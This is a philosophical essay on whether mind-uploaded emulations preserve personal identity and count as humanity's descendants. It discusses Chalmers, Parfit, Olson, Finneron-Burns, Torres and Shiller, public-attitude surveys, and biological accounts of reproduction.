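Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that a person could survive uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a circuit that does exactly the same job. If each operation leaves the same person as before, then the person after the hundredth, who has no biological brain left, is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that a particular operation ended him. But the surgeons could replace as little as one neuron at a time, and nobody thinks we die when one of our neurons does. Chalmers then speeds up the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement, which amounts to destructive uploading.

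Arguments of this form can lead to false conclusions. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, but removing enough grains leaves no heap. One could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades as the circuits replace his brain, though it isn't clear why we should believe that he fades at all. Chalmers thinks the pessimist does better to stress the intermediate stages. Each new circuit joins a working brain that is still mostly Dave's, whereas no such stages connect a sliced brain to the model someone later starts. A ship whose owners replace its planks over the years is plausibly the same ship, while a duplicate they build from scratch arguably isn't.

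The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves the person, but says he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident only that gradual uploading preserves the person. The best argument for survival therefore supports a procedure that nobody knows how to carry out, since the methods researchers are developing start by slicing up a dead brain. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a compromise proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of the brain, connect each to an artificial half, let consciousness spread across, and then join the artificial halves together. This is meant to keep consciousness continuous without replacing neurons one by one.

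Philosophers' judgments about such cases depend heavily on what they already think a person is. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveler out of new matter. Among those who favored a psychological view of personal identity, 67% said that the traveler survives and 22% that the traveler dies. Among those who favored a biological view, 12% said that the traveler survives and 70% that the traveler dies. The survey didn't ask about uploading, but those with a biological view would probably be no more likely to say that a person survives it, since uploading doesn't even rebuild the body.

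### One woman and two emulations

Suppose a laboratory scans Ruth, a judge who has always wanted to write novels, using some future method that leaves her unharmed. The staff start an emulation from the scan and duplicate it before it has had any experiences, so that two are running. Ruth resolved before the scan that the first emulation would continue her legal work and the second would write. Parfit would call this a q-intention, because one person forms it and another may carry it out. It should work better than asking a friend, since each emulation wakes up having made the resolution. But it can't resolve a conflict between duty and desire. If Ruth longs to write but thinks it her duty to remain a judge, the emulation assigned to the law will also long to write.

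Ruth herself goes home, retires at sixty and dies at eighty. The main theories describe the three of them differently, and under some, the description also changes if the scan destroys Ruth's brain and the laboratory runs only one emulation.

| Theory | Ruth at sixty | The judge and the novelist | A single emulation after a destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ruth | Two other beings who remember her life | Someone else, because Ruth is dead |
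| Non-branching psychological continuity | No psychological ground for calling her Ruth | No ground for calling either of them Ruth | Ruth |
| Closest continuer | Ruth | Two other beings | Ruth |
| Parfit's talk of selves | A future self of Ruth at fifty | Two more future selves of Ruth at fifty | A future self of Ruth at fifty |

The second row looks absurd because Ruth's claim to be Ruth seems to weaken when somebody starts a program in another building. The criterion comes from Parfit, who proposed that two people are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and neither exists alongside a rival who is also continuous with the other. He offered this only as a sufficient condition, and he thought that when continuity branches, each branch should matter as much as identity would have. On that view, the judge and the novelist would have as much of what matters as Ruth does on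 the day after the scan.

Chalmers worries that they would then also have the same rights, including rights to her house and her friends. They might, but a society could leave the house to Ruth for practical reasons. Many societies used to leave the whole estate to the eldest son without considering the younger sons any less their father's children.

The closest-continuer theory's answers are the most natural while Ruth is alive but very odd after she dies. Chalmers notes that its supporters might accept even an upload reconstructed from old records as survival, once the biological person is gone. So when Ruth dies at eighty, one of the emulations might qualify as Ruth. If they are equally close to her, neither is the closest, so neither is Ruth. If somebody then deletes the novelist, the judge becomes the closest continuer, and Ruth is alive again even though the deletion did not change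 the judge.

We can say that the judge and the novelist descend from Ruth without settling any of this. A child is a different person from its parent and is still a descendant. The scan caused both emulations to exist, and they have her memories and character because she had them first, so they descend from her causally and psychologically even if the biological theory of identity is right. Identity would even rule out descent in the ordinary sense, since Ruth at sixty is not a descendant of Ruth at fifty. The pessimistic view is terrible news for someone about to undergo a destructive scan, but it has little bearing on whether people leave descendants, because humans have always died and left descendants who were different people.

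"Later stage" fits best when a single emulation follows a destructive scan and one accepts a psychological theory. It fits the judge and the novelist badly. Parfit imagined dividing his mind during a math exam to try two methods at once and reuniting it a few minutes later, and he thought that only one person would have sat the exam. If the halves never reunited and developed in different ways, it would make less and less sense to speak of one person. A spur that runs for an hour is closer to the exam case, though its memories never rejoin the rest. After thirty years of law and thirty years of fiction, it has long stopped being useful to call the judge and the novelist one person.

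The word "twin" has some support. Chalmers says that on the pessimistic view, destructive uploading is at best like making a "digital twin" of someone while destroying them. Practical Ethics compares Watanabe's procedure to the splitting of an early embryo, which happens in about one in 200 and produces identical twins. The post's answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." "Twin" describes the relation between the judge and the novelist well. They share a past self, but neither is continuous with the other, because Parfit's chains run in only one direction of time. The word also roughly describes their relation to Ruth after the scan. But embryos split before they have any memories, so a twin's character doesn't come from its sibling's life, whereas the judge and the novelist both got fifty years of memories from Ruth.

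"Descendant" is the best word for the emulations' relation to Ruth, the woman who was scanned. It is accurate under every theory that denies they are her, and it conveys that they are indebted to her. It understates how similar they are at first, since on waking the novelist is far more like Ruth than any daughter could be. That resemblance would fade with time, and probably fade further over long chains of copies.

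### From persons to humanity

Humanity has continued so far even though people's memories have died with them, so psychological continuity can't be what has kept it going. The view that humanity continues wherever human minds do therefore needs a different basis, and its defenders mostly appeal to what makes humanity valuable.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This influential definition doesn't mention the human species. In a 2013 paper, he said that by "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, because there is no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. If we evolved or altered ourselves until we no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, he wrote, "this need not be in any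 sense a catastrophe."

Toby Ord reaches a similar view from ethics. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we ever "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that if humanity consists in reasoning, culture and discovery, it would continue in a world where everyone has uploaded and no biological humans remain, provided the uploads do all of these. She rejects that conclusion, but one of her cases gives some support to the thinking behind it. If a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but many people would say that humanity had ended.

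Bostrom's phrase would also cover another intelligent species that evolved on Earth after we died out, perhaps from raccoons. MichaelA (2020), in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, prefers "humanity or its descendants" for this reason, and notes that Bostrom didn't consider such a substitute species part of humanity's future. Ord's wording excludes such a species, since we would not have given rise to it. So even a definition based on the value of minds needs to include descent. The descent needn't be genetic, and emulations of people would easily have enough of it.

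### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacing humanity on the basis of value alone, without requiring that our successors descend from us. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, and that we can leave out our worst traits. He starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly better off if this harms future generations far more than it helps us, even if our choice also changes which people will exist. He sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should make future generations much better off when we would lose comparatively little. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, so he concludes that once we can make them, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to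 make room for them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, humans would have fewer and fewer children, or one generation would have none, and the last people would have "artificial progeny" for company. He does not call this a duty, and parents might still have a right to have biological children.

He also answers several objections. If a good life needs struggle, designers could include the right amount of it. Improving humans instead would probably be harder than starting afresh, and the improved humans would still need food and land. If variety is valuable, artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and a small human community could remain to add to that variety. He thinks a skeptic would do better to doubt that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognize one, to find something valuable and irreplaceable in us, or to deny that we owe future generations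 much.

Shiller's argument also counts against emulations. They would be free of cancer and joint pain and would need no farmland, but a faithful emulation of a jealous, short-tempered person would be jealous and short-tempered too. Emulations are meant to copy people faithfully, and by Shiller's standard much of that faithfulness is a defect. By the same standard, designed minds would be better successors than either Ruth's grandchildren or her emulations. Anyone who wants emulations in particular to succeed us must therefore care about something besides how well the successors' lives go, most likely their connection to people who have lived.

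That connection also matters for Shiller's principle, which applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. For people who want human descendants, having none is a large part of the sacrifice. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favoring one's own race or sex. But a couple who have their own child, when they could have helped bring a happier stranger into the world, don't seem guilty of anything similar. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, gives more weight to the attachment. He argues that constructed beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

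### Who counts as "us"

People who worry about AI need a definition of humanity, and Sauchelli sets out the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. "Us" has to be broad enough to include at least some of our descendants, since few people would say that we had died out if our great-great-grandchildren slowly evolved into a new species that still spoke our languages and enjoyed our music. It also has to be narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI, because otherwise a machine that killed everyone and carried on alone would count as our survival.

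Sauchelli first tries a property called H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to them. H covers the evolved descendants and excludes the machine, but it also excludes every emulation. People who expect to survive as uploads can't use it, because if they are right, everyone could lose H without anyone ceasing to exist. Requiring a biological nervous system instead, on the theory that minds like ours can't exist without one, would also exclude emulations.

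The psychological approach has the opposite problem. If we are essentially minds with a certain kind of memory, intention and consciousness, and the right program can have these, then Sauchelli sees no bar to counting some superintelligent AI systems among us. Their takeover might still be a catastrophe, particularly if they killed people, but it would not necessarily be our extinction. The approach also implies that we could die out if something cut everyone's chains of memory at once, even if every body stayed healthy. However, Sauchelli doubts that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are, and so doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be among us.

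We have good reason to fear a hostile successor, but its hostility is a poor test of whether it is one of us. Ord's requirement that new members of humanity be moral agents doesn't necessarily exclude a dangerous AI, because a moral agent can understand moral reasons and still ignore them. Plenty of humans have done so, and we count their crimes as things that humans did. If a clan of emulations expropriated the biological humans, as Caplan warned, the clan would still have its human ancestry.

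Lineage is a better test if it can be psychological as well as genetic. We might count a being as part of humanity if it has a roughly human kind of mind and descends from humans in either way. Ruth's grandchildren would count, though they have none of her memories, and so would the judge and the novelist, who have none of her DNA. The clever raccoons would not, nor would an AI that engineers built from scratch, whether hostile or friendly. Some cases are unclear because psychological descent comes in degrees. For example, Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI that reconstructs a dead person from videos, letters and other people's testimony. The result would be somewhere between an emulation and a well-informed invention.

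Sauchelli objects that H is a loose, disjunctive property, which may be the wrong sort of thing to determine what we are. The same objection can be made to the "or" in this test. Someone with a psychological theory of persons can reply that both kinds of descent produce another human mind. An animalist, who thinks that each of us is a living organism, has no reason to accept this reply, because on that view the judge and the novelist were never the same kind of thing as Ruth.

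## The view that humanity ends with human bodies

Suppose everyone alive leaves an emulation behind, as Ruth did, and the last biological human then dies of old age. The emulations keep judging cases, writing novels and remembering their grandmothers' kitchens. Some philosophers hold that humanity would still have ended. Eric Olson's arguments lead to this conclusion from a view about what each of us is, while Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from what we value in humanity.

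### Olson's argument that we are animals

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson disputes the assumption that uploading could literally move a person from a body to a computer. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person. But he argues that it wouldn't follow that any of us could become such a person, just as the possibility of gods wouldn't imply that we could become gods.

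His main argument starts from the claim that we seem to be material things, since we can see and touch ourselves. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as our bodies mostly do through metabolism, but not all at once. So nobody can move a material thing just by sending information about it. You can't send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. A brain scan yields only information, and the computer that runs the emulation contains none of the original's matter. If Ruth is a material thing, then the scan didn't move her into the computer.

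Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism. When Ruth looks in the mirror, she sees an animal with her size, mass and temperature. The scan may leave this animal unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but it doesn't turn the animal into information and put it in the computer. The computer was also never an embryo, as the animal was. Saying that we are brains doesn't make the emulation Ruth either, because a scan doesn't move her brain into the computer.

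One way to resist is to deny that we are material things. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests that a person is a pattern that persists while the matter comes and goes. Olson replies that many things can share a pattern, as every copy of *Moby-Dick* shares the same sequence of words, and that a pattern can't change. If you rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs get a new pattern, but the square doesn't become a circle. Ruth does change, since she is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, so she can't be a pattern, though she may have one.

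Olson thinks defenders of uploading do better with the theory that things have parts in time as well as in space. On this theory, one object is made up of Ruth until the scan and the judge afterwards, so something does pass from a body to a computer. But the theory also implies many other such objects, including one made up of Ruth until midnight and her neighbor afterwards. If Ruth were going to be killed at dawn, that object's survival would not comfort her. Olson suggests that for the object made up of Ruth and the judge to count as a person, Ruth would need the same kind of reason to care about the judge as she has to care about her own future.

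Olson tests this with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan you harmlessly, start an emulation, and let you choose whether they torture the emulation or the human being with your body. He would far rather they tortured the emulation, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish he wouldn't care about it at all. He concludes that uploading doesn't seem to preserve what matters in survival, though he says he isn't very confident.

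Even if Olson is right that neither the judge nor the novelist is Ruth, the emulations could still be her descendants, just as her daughter is her descendant without being Ruth. The kidnapping case has even less to do with descent, because Olson is asking about a concern you would have even if you would do nothing to save your own mother from unbearable pain. Anyone that selfish would also let the kidnappers torture their child in their place. The test therefore excludes the kind of concern that people have for their descendants.

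An animalist who denies that emulations are descendants needs a further premise, such as that an organism's descendants must be organisms. That premise is about reproduction, and someone can accept animalism without it.

If each of us is an animal, as animalism holds, and humanity is made up of us, then a world without such animals has none of us in it. Sauchelli describes a case that makes this hard to accept. The environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Later they may decide to return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to say that we had died out, because the original organisms wouldn't have survived the change. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and with some reason, since apparently the same people would still be there, with their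 brains, memories and marriages. The case suggests that we could survive without a whole living body, but it doesn't show that emulations would count as us, because they don't have even the brain.

### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, rather than from a theory of what a person is. On that definition, humanity lasts until the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies, which she thinks is too generous.

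In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In another, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity would be over in both cases, and also if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which humans survive as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that any came before it. Frick says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

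Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would want human beings to be the ones who reason and flourish, and she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing." On this definition, emulations that replaced us would end humanity even if they did everything that humans do. If only abilities and flourishing mattered, emulations could carry humanity on and perhaps do better than we have, since Finneron-Burns notes that uploads wouldn't catch diseases and might have much more time for "robot games and leisure".

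Her cases support only part of this definition. In each one, human bodies are present but something else is missing, so the cases are evidence that bodies aren't enough, but not that they are necessary. To show that bodies are necessary, she needs a case where only the bodies are missing. Her only candidate is replacement by machines, which is the case in dispute. Frick's example even slightly favors emulations, because his generations have lost their connection to the past, whereas a clan would remember living at least one human life.

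Her comparison of humanity to a forest supports her view better. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making more sphinxes, but we can't preserve a forest without new trees, because every tree dies. Humanity also lasts only if new members replace the old, and presumably the new members must be the right sort of thing. If someone replaced each dying oak with a machine that gave the same shade and sheltered the same birds, the valley would keep much of what the forest had provided, but it would no longer have a forest. At first sight, a world of emulations seems much the same. But the machines would inherit nothing from the oaks they replaced, whereas the judge inherited Ruth's memories.

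Evolution also poses a problem for the definition. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk wouldn't mind if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of the same genus, which she takes as a sign that the species isn't what people want to preserve. So she needs to say how much a human body can change before it stops being one. If our evolved descendants would count because they came from us, then ancestry matters as well as anatomy, and emulations have human ancestry of a kind.

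She also concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This doesn't follow from a definition of humanity. Someone could agree that emulations aren't part of humanity and still much prefer a planet full of happy emulations to an empty one, just as a person who has to leave a house might rather have strangers live in it than have it burn down. Caplan's doubt that emulations would be conscious gave him a reason to find them no consolation, but the machines Finneron-Burns describes have experiences and emotions.

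### Whether kinship needs a justification

Finneron-Burns accepts that she has to explain why bodies matter, and she appeals to Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Williams distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Although it makes no difference to the cosmos whether humans or robots write symphonies, it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with other humans.

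Sauchelli doesn't find this persuasive. He thinks we need a strong enough reason why such kinship should matter to us before we let it guide rational choices, such as a choice between policies. The fact that people feel it wouldn't be enough.

Williams would probably have rejected this demand. He thought that nothing is important from a cosmic point of view, so the lack of a cosmic justification is no special problem for loyalty to humanity. In his best-known example, benevolent and far-sighted aliens come to Earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that the only question left for a human would then be which side to be on. Handfield similarly argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but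 he expects that these will eventually favor hastening the end of the species.

This answers part of Sauchelli's objection. Parents don't have to prove their child is better than other children before rescuing it first, and people may likewise not have to prove that human bodies are special before wanting more of them to exist. But people have also felt this sort of kinship with their own race and used it to justify terrible policies, so it is reasonable to ask for more justification than the feeling when a policy would affect others.

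Williams's example also depends on the aliens being strangers. With emulations, it is much less clear who counts as an outsider. If Ruth's brother talked to the judge about their father's funeral, he might well feel that he was talking to one of his own. By Williams's standards, that feeling would count as much as the feelings of a cousin who wanted nothing to do with her. Williams gives Finneron-Burns a good reason to take felt kinship seriously, but no reason to limit it to beings with human bodies.

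### Torres on the kinds of extinction

The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres (2023) argues in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that people often use "human extinction" to mean different things. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction happens if our species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. A world of emulations could involve terminal or normative extinction, or both, but not final extinction.

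| Future | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations live alongside biological humans | No | No | No |
| Only emulations remain, and they are conscious | Yes | No | Only if successors ought to have something else, such as human bodies |
| Only emulations remain, and they are not conscious | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |
| Nobody remains | Yes | Yes | No, because there are no successors |

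Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so it takes very little to avoid final extinction. Even an AI that killed everyone and made paperclips forever would qualify. Most of the disagreement about emulations is therefore about normative extinction, which depends on what a successor ought to have. Many people would say consciousness, Finneron-Burns would presumably add a human body, and someone else might say that a successor ought to descend from us.

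In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres argues against digital successors of every kind, including uploaded people. Torres first argues that an upload wouldn't be you, quoting the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading "a very technologically sophisticated (and likely very, very expensive) form of suicide." Programs can have duplicates, but Torres thinks it makes no sense to say that a self can, because someone with one copy in France and another in China would be in two places at once. Parfit's divided brain raises the same puzzle, but it doesn't arise for descent, since a woman can have one child in France and another in China.

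Torres's second argument is that some people who say they want to prevent human extinction define "humanity" to include our posthuman successors, and worry only about final extinction. By their definition, our species could die out next year without human extinction having happened. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) gives the example of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", even if these are not biological. Torres points out that someone who wants to preserve our species and someone who hopes to replace it could both say that we should avoid human extinction.

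This is a fair warning to listeners, but calling it a trick goes too far when writers state their definition openly, as Greaves and MacAskill do. Their definition also can't settle whether emulations are human, because it already contains the word "descendants".

Torres calls the hope for such successors "pro-extinctionist". *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) explains that the label applies if "humanity" means our species, because *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. That prediction depends on how the successors would behave, and emulations might leave biological humans alone.

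It is less clear why Torres thinks that the loss of the species would be bad in itself. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct and holds, with some qualifications, an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only insofar as going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. On this view, our disappearance would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. The same should be true if everyone also left an emulation behind, as long as the scans harmed no one. Torres has some sympathy for the rival view that being extinct would involve further losses, and may be relying on it here. Otherwise, the objection must be to how the replacement would happen.

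In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and predicts that billionaires would never let the rest of us join them. In Hanson's scenario, employers would choose a thousand originals from billions of people, which would also leave out almost everyone. The risk of exclusion seems to be Torres's best argument, since people who had no emulations and had lost their place in the world would hardly care whether the word "humanity" still applied to somebody.

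In the same article, Torres says uploaded humans would be a new species of "digital posthumans" who would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories so easily that they might all merge into a hive mind. Torres also rejects the idea that replacing humanity with AI would be like one generation replacing another, which Torres thinks follows from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's comparisons between people and language models. The comparison to generations does look weak for language models, but it is better for emulations, because each would have grown out of one person's life. A faithful emulation of Ruth could no more merge with her neighbors than Ruth can, unless somebody altered it first.

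Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes a similar case, and concludes that Altman wants humanity to avoid extinction by going extinct. This is consistent in Torres's terms, whether or not it is desirable, because digitizing everyone would be a way to avoid final extinction through terminal extinction.

### What surveys show about attitudes to uploading

Finneron-Burns says that her definition reflects what many people value, and Torres says that most of us equate humanity with our species. Surveys have tested some related attitudes. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, reports four studies with 952 participants in total, including a pilot with 268 US residents. In the pilot, participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy the workings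 of each to a computer. His body then falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer.

People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more inclined to condemn uploading, and those who knew a lot of science fiction were more inclined to approve. The findings did not depend on whether the scientist's body died, or on whether he ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which would be surprising if they agreed with Pigliucci that uploading is suicide.

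In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 participants a similar story. Participants answered nine questions, such as whether the scientist had acted in a morally correct way and whether his decision was appalling. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval.

| Belief about an afterlife | Participants | Average approval |
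|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 |

The overall average was about 4.2, slightly above the midpoint. Participants who felt more strongly that their lives mattered tended to approve somewhat less, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). About two-thirds of the people recruited were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious sample would probably have approved less. Still, these figures aren't evidence of general horror at the idea of leaving the body.

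These findings offer little evidence about humanity, however. The story is about one man, and its premise is that he wakes up in the computer, which Olson denies could happen. A participant could approve of his decision and still be appalled if everyone else did the same.

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri report that people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. So the idea that Torres finds incoherent apparently makes sense to many people. They could all be mistaken, but their judgments are a problem for anyone who appeals to common opinion. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey measures moral concern for digital copies of human brains. People also feel moral concern for dogs, so such concern wouldn't make the copies part of humanity.

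Opinions may change as well. The post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes a finding from the 2018 research that older people condemned uploading more than younger people did. The researchers thought this might be partly because younger people had grown up with books and films about transferring consciousness. If kinship depends on what people feel, as Finneron-Burns holds, a generation that grew up among emulations might draw the boundary of humanity differently.

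None of these questions is about descent. Laakasuo comes closest in *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), where he tries to explain the link with sexual disgust. He points out that nobody could have a biological child with a person who had digitized their brain. Digital copies could reproduce without sex, by dividing like amoebas. If he is right, some people may condemn uploading partly because it threatens the usual way of having descendants. But the researchers asked participants whether the scientist had done something wrong, not whether he was still his parents' son or whether copies of him would be his descendants.

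## Whether reproduction and species membership require genes

To deny that Ruth's emulations are her descendants, an animalist must also claim that an organism's descendants must be organisms. Whether that is true depends on what reproduction is, which philosophers of biology have debated for decades, largely because viruses, strawberries and many other things don't reproduce the way people do. David Hull, James Griesemer and Peter Godfrey-Smith developed three of the best-known accounts. None of them was writing about emulations, so this section extends their accounts to a new case.

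Scanning and copying must each be assessed as possible forms of reproduction. Scanning produces an emulation from a living brain. Copying produces one emulation from another, as when the laboratory duplicated Ruth's first emulation to get a judge and a novelist. A clan begins with a single scan and may then grow by a billion copies.

### Hull on replicators and interactors

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 as a more general term than "gene". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recounts, he later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and he called the organisms that genes build "vehicles". Hull thought "vehicle" sounded too passive and replaced it with "interactor". A replicator passes on its structure largely intact, while an interactor deals with its environment as a unit and, by succeeding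 or failing, affects which replicators get copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* quotes Hull's definition of natural selection, in which the spread and extinction of interactors cause some replicators to persist better than others. Over time this process produces a lineage, a sequence in which earlier things give rise to later ones, and no part of the process requires DNA.

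Dawkins gave two reasons why a whole organism can't be a replicator. Sexual reproduction mixes two parents' genes, so a child gets only half of each parent's. Organisms also generally can't pass on changes to their own structure, so a child doesn't inherit what her parents learned. Neither reason applies to emulations. If a laboratory copies an emulated judge after ten years of work, the copy knows everything she has learned, and all of it comes from one parent. The emulated judge is therefore a replicator. She is also an interactor if people decide whether to copy her by how well she works.

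The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher treated all the genes of an asexual organism as a single gene, because they are inherited together. In a clan of emulations, each copy would likewise inherit a whole mind. If one member learns Mandarin and another learns surgery, copying either one can't produce a member who knows both, so one of them will have to study the other's skill. Sexual reproduction can combine useful genes from separate lines, though it can't pass on either skill.

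The scan is harder to classify, because whether something is a copy depends on how finely one describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this as a general problem for replicators, since no two objects are identical under a fine enough description. The problem hardly matters for two emulations, whose data can match bit for bit. But Ruth's brain and her first emulation match, at best, in how their neurons signal, and have nothing in common at the level of molecules. The scan therefore counts as replication if signaling is the right level of description. That level seems reasonable for anyone interested in memory and character, but Hull's definition doesn't settle which level is right.

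### Griesemer's requirement of shared matter

Griesemer thought that the concept of a replicator left out too much of how organisms produce one another, so he proposed the "reproducer" instead. *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?* (Piotrowska, 2018) explains his two requirements. Some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent, and through them the parent must give the offspring the ability to develop into something that can reproduce. A child, which develops from an egg that was part of its mother, meets both requirements. Without the second, donating a kidney would count as reproduction.

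The scan and the copying both fail the first requirement. As Olson pointed out, a scan yields only information, and copying an emulation writes the same data onto other hardware. Copying also fails the second requirement. Griesemer thinks that organisms have to acquire the capacity to reproduce, and that new variation arises while they do, but the novelist could be copied a second after she wakes, without developing first. Griesemer would presumably classify both events as "copying" rather than reproduction.

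He defends the requirement of shared matter with the example of an artist who paints a replica of the *Mona Lisa*. The original is not the replica's ancestor, because the artist produced the replica. Piotrowska similarly considers the lab technician, rather than the original genome, to be the cause of synthetic DNA. By this reasoning, Ruth's emulation would be the work of the laboratory.

The comparison is weaker for a scan than for a painting. A painter makes choices and may get the smile wrong. The laboratory's staff would follow the same steps for anyone, and the emulation remembers Ruth's childhood rather than her neighbor's because they scanned Ruth's brain. Their role is like that of an embryologist who injects a sperm into an egg, which doesn't make the embryologist the child's parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Griesemer has replied that Godfrey-Smith reads too much into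 the requirement, and that the main concern is that parents cause their offspring. If that is the main concern, the scan comes closer to reproduction than Griesemer's definition suggests.

### Godfrey-Smith on reproduction without shared matter

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from an everyday concept of reproduction, in which one or more particular individuals are mainly responsible for bringing a new individual of broadly the same kind into existence. This distinguishes reproduction from growth, the appearance of things without definite parents, and the production of waste and artifacts.

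Godfrey-Smith's main evidence against Griesemer comes from retroviruses such as HIV. The virus causes an infected cell to copy the viral sequence into its own DNA, and the cell later makes the RNA and protein of new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, the new particles contain no material from the old one. Yet retroviruses clearly have parents and offspring, and they evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this "formal reproduction", because the parent determines the offspring's form without supplying its matter. He also distinguishes simple reproducers such as bacteria, which use their own machinery, from "scaffolded" reproducers such as viruses, which depend on something else to reproduce them.

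Copying an emulation fits this account well, because it produces a new individual of the same kind whose characteristics come from a particular earlier one. Copying requires a computer, but it can still count as reproduction, since viruses also need a cell to reproduce.

One could still object that the clan is growing rather than reproducing. Botanists have had a similar argument about plants. All Red Delicious apple trees derive from one tree in Iowa, and the biologist Daniel Janzen suggested thinking of a whole clone of dandelions as one very large tree without a trunk. On this view, the judge and the novelist would be two branches of one scattered individual. Godfrey-Smith replies that if reproduction required a genetically new individual, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, although bacteria plainly evolve. Natural selection can act on the plants that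 a strawberry's runners produce if those plants vary and pass on their variations. The judge and the novelist would soon differ a good deal, and would pass on all their differences.

The scan meets the first two conditions, at least when it leaves Ruth alive, but it is doubtful that an emulation is the same kind of thing as a person. It has no cells, and a company builds it, which makes it look like an artifact. Godfrey-Smith allows parents and offspring to look very different. A fern's spores grow into small, flat plants that look nothing like ferns, but these plants produce ferns again. Emulations differ from this case because they only give rise to more emulations.

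A destructive scan that produces one emulation may also fail to count as reproduction because it doesn't increase the number of individuals. The biologist John Maynard Smith preferred the word "multiplication" to "reproduction". Godfrey-Smith notes that the boundary between reproduction and transformation can be unclear. His example is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of its kind misfold. He considers this a very dubious case of reproduction because the "offspring" already existed and only changed shape.

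| Account | The scan | Copying one emulation into two |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | Replication, if matching neural signals is enough | Replication |
| Griesemer | Not reproduction | Not reproduction |
| Godfrey-Smith | Borderline formal reproduction | Formal reproduction with outside help |

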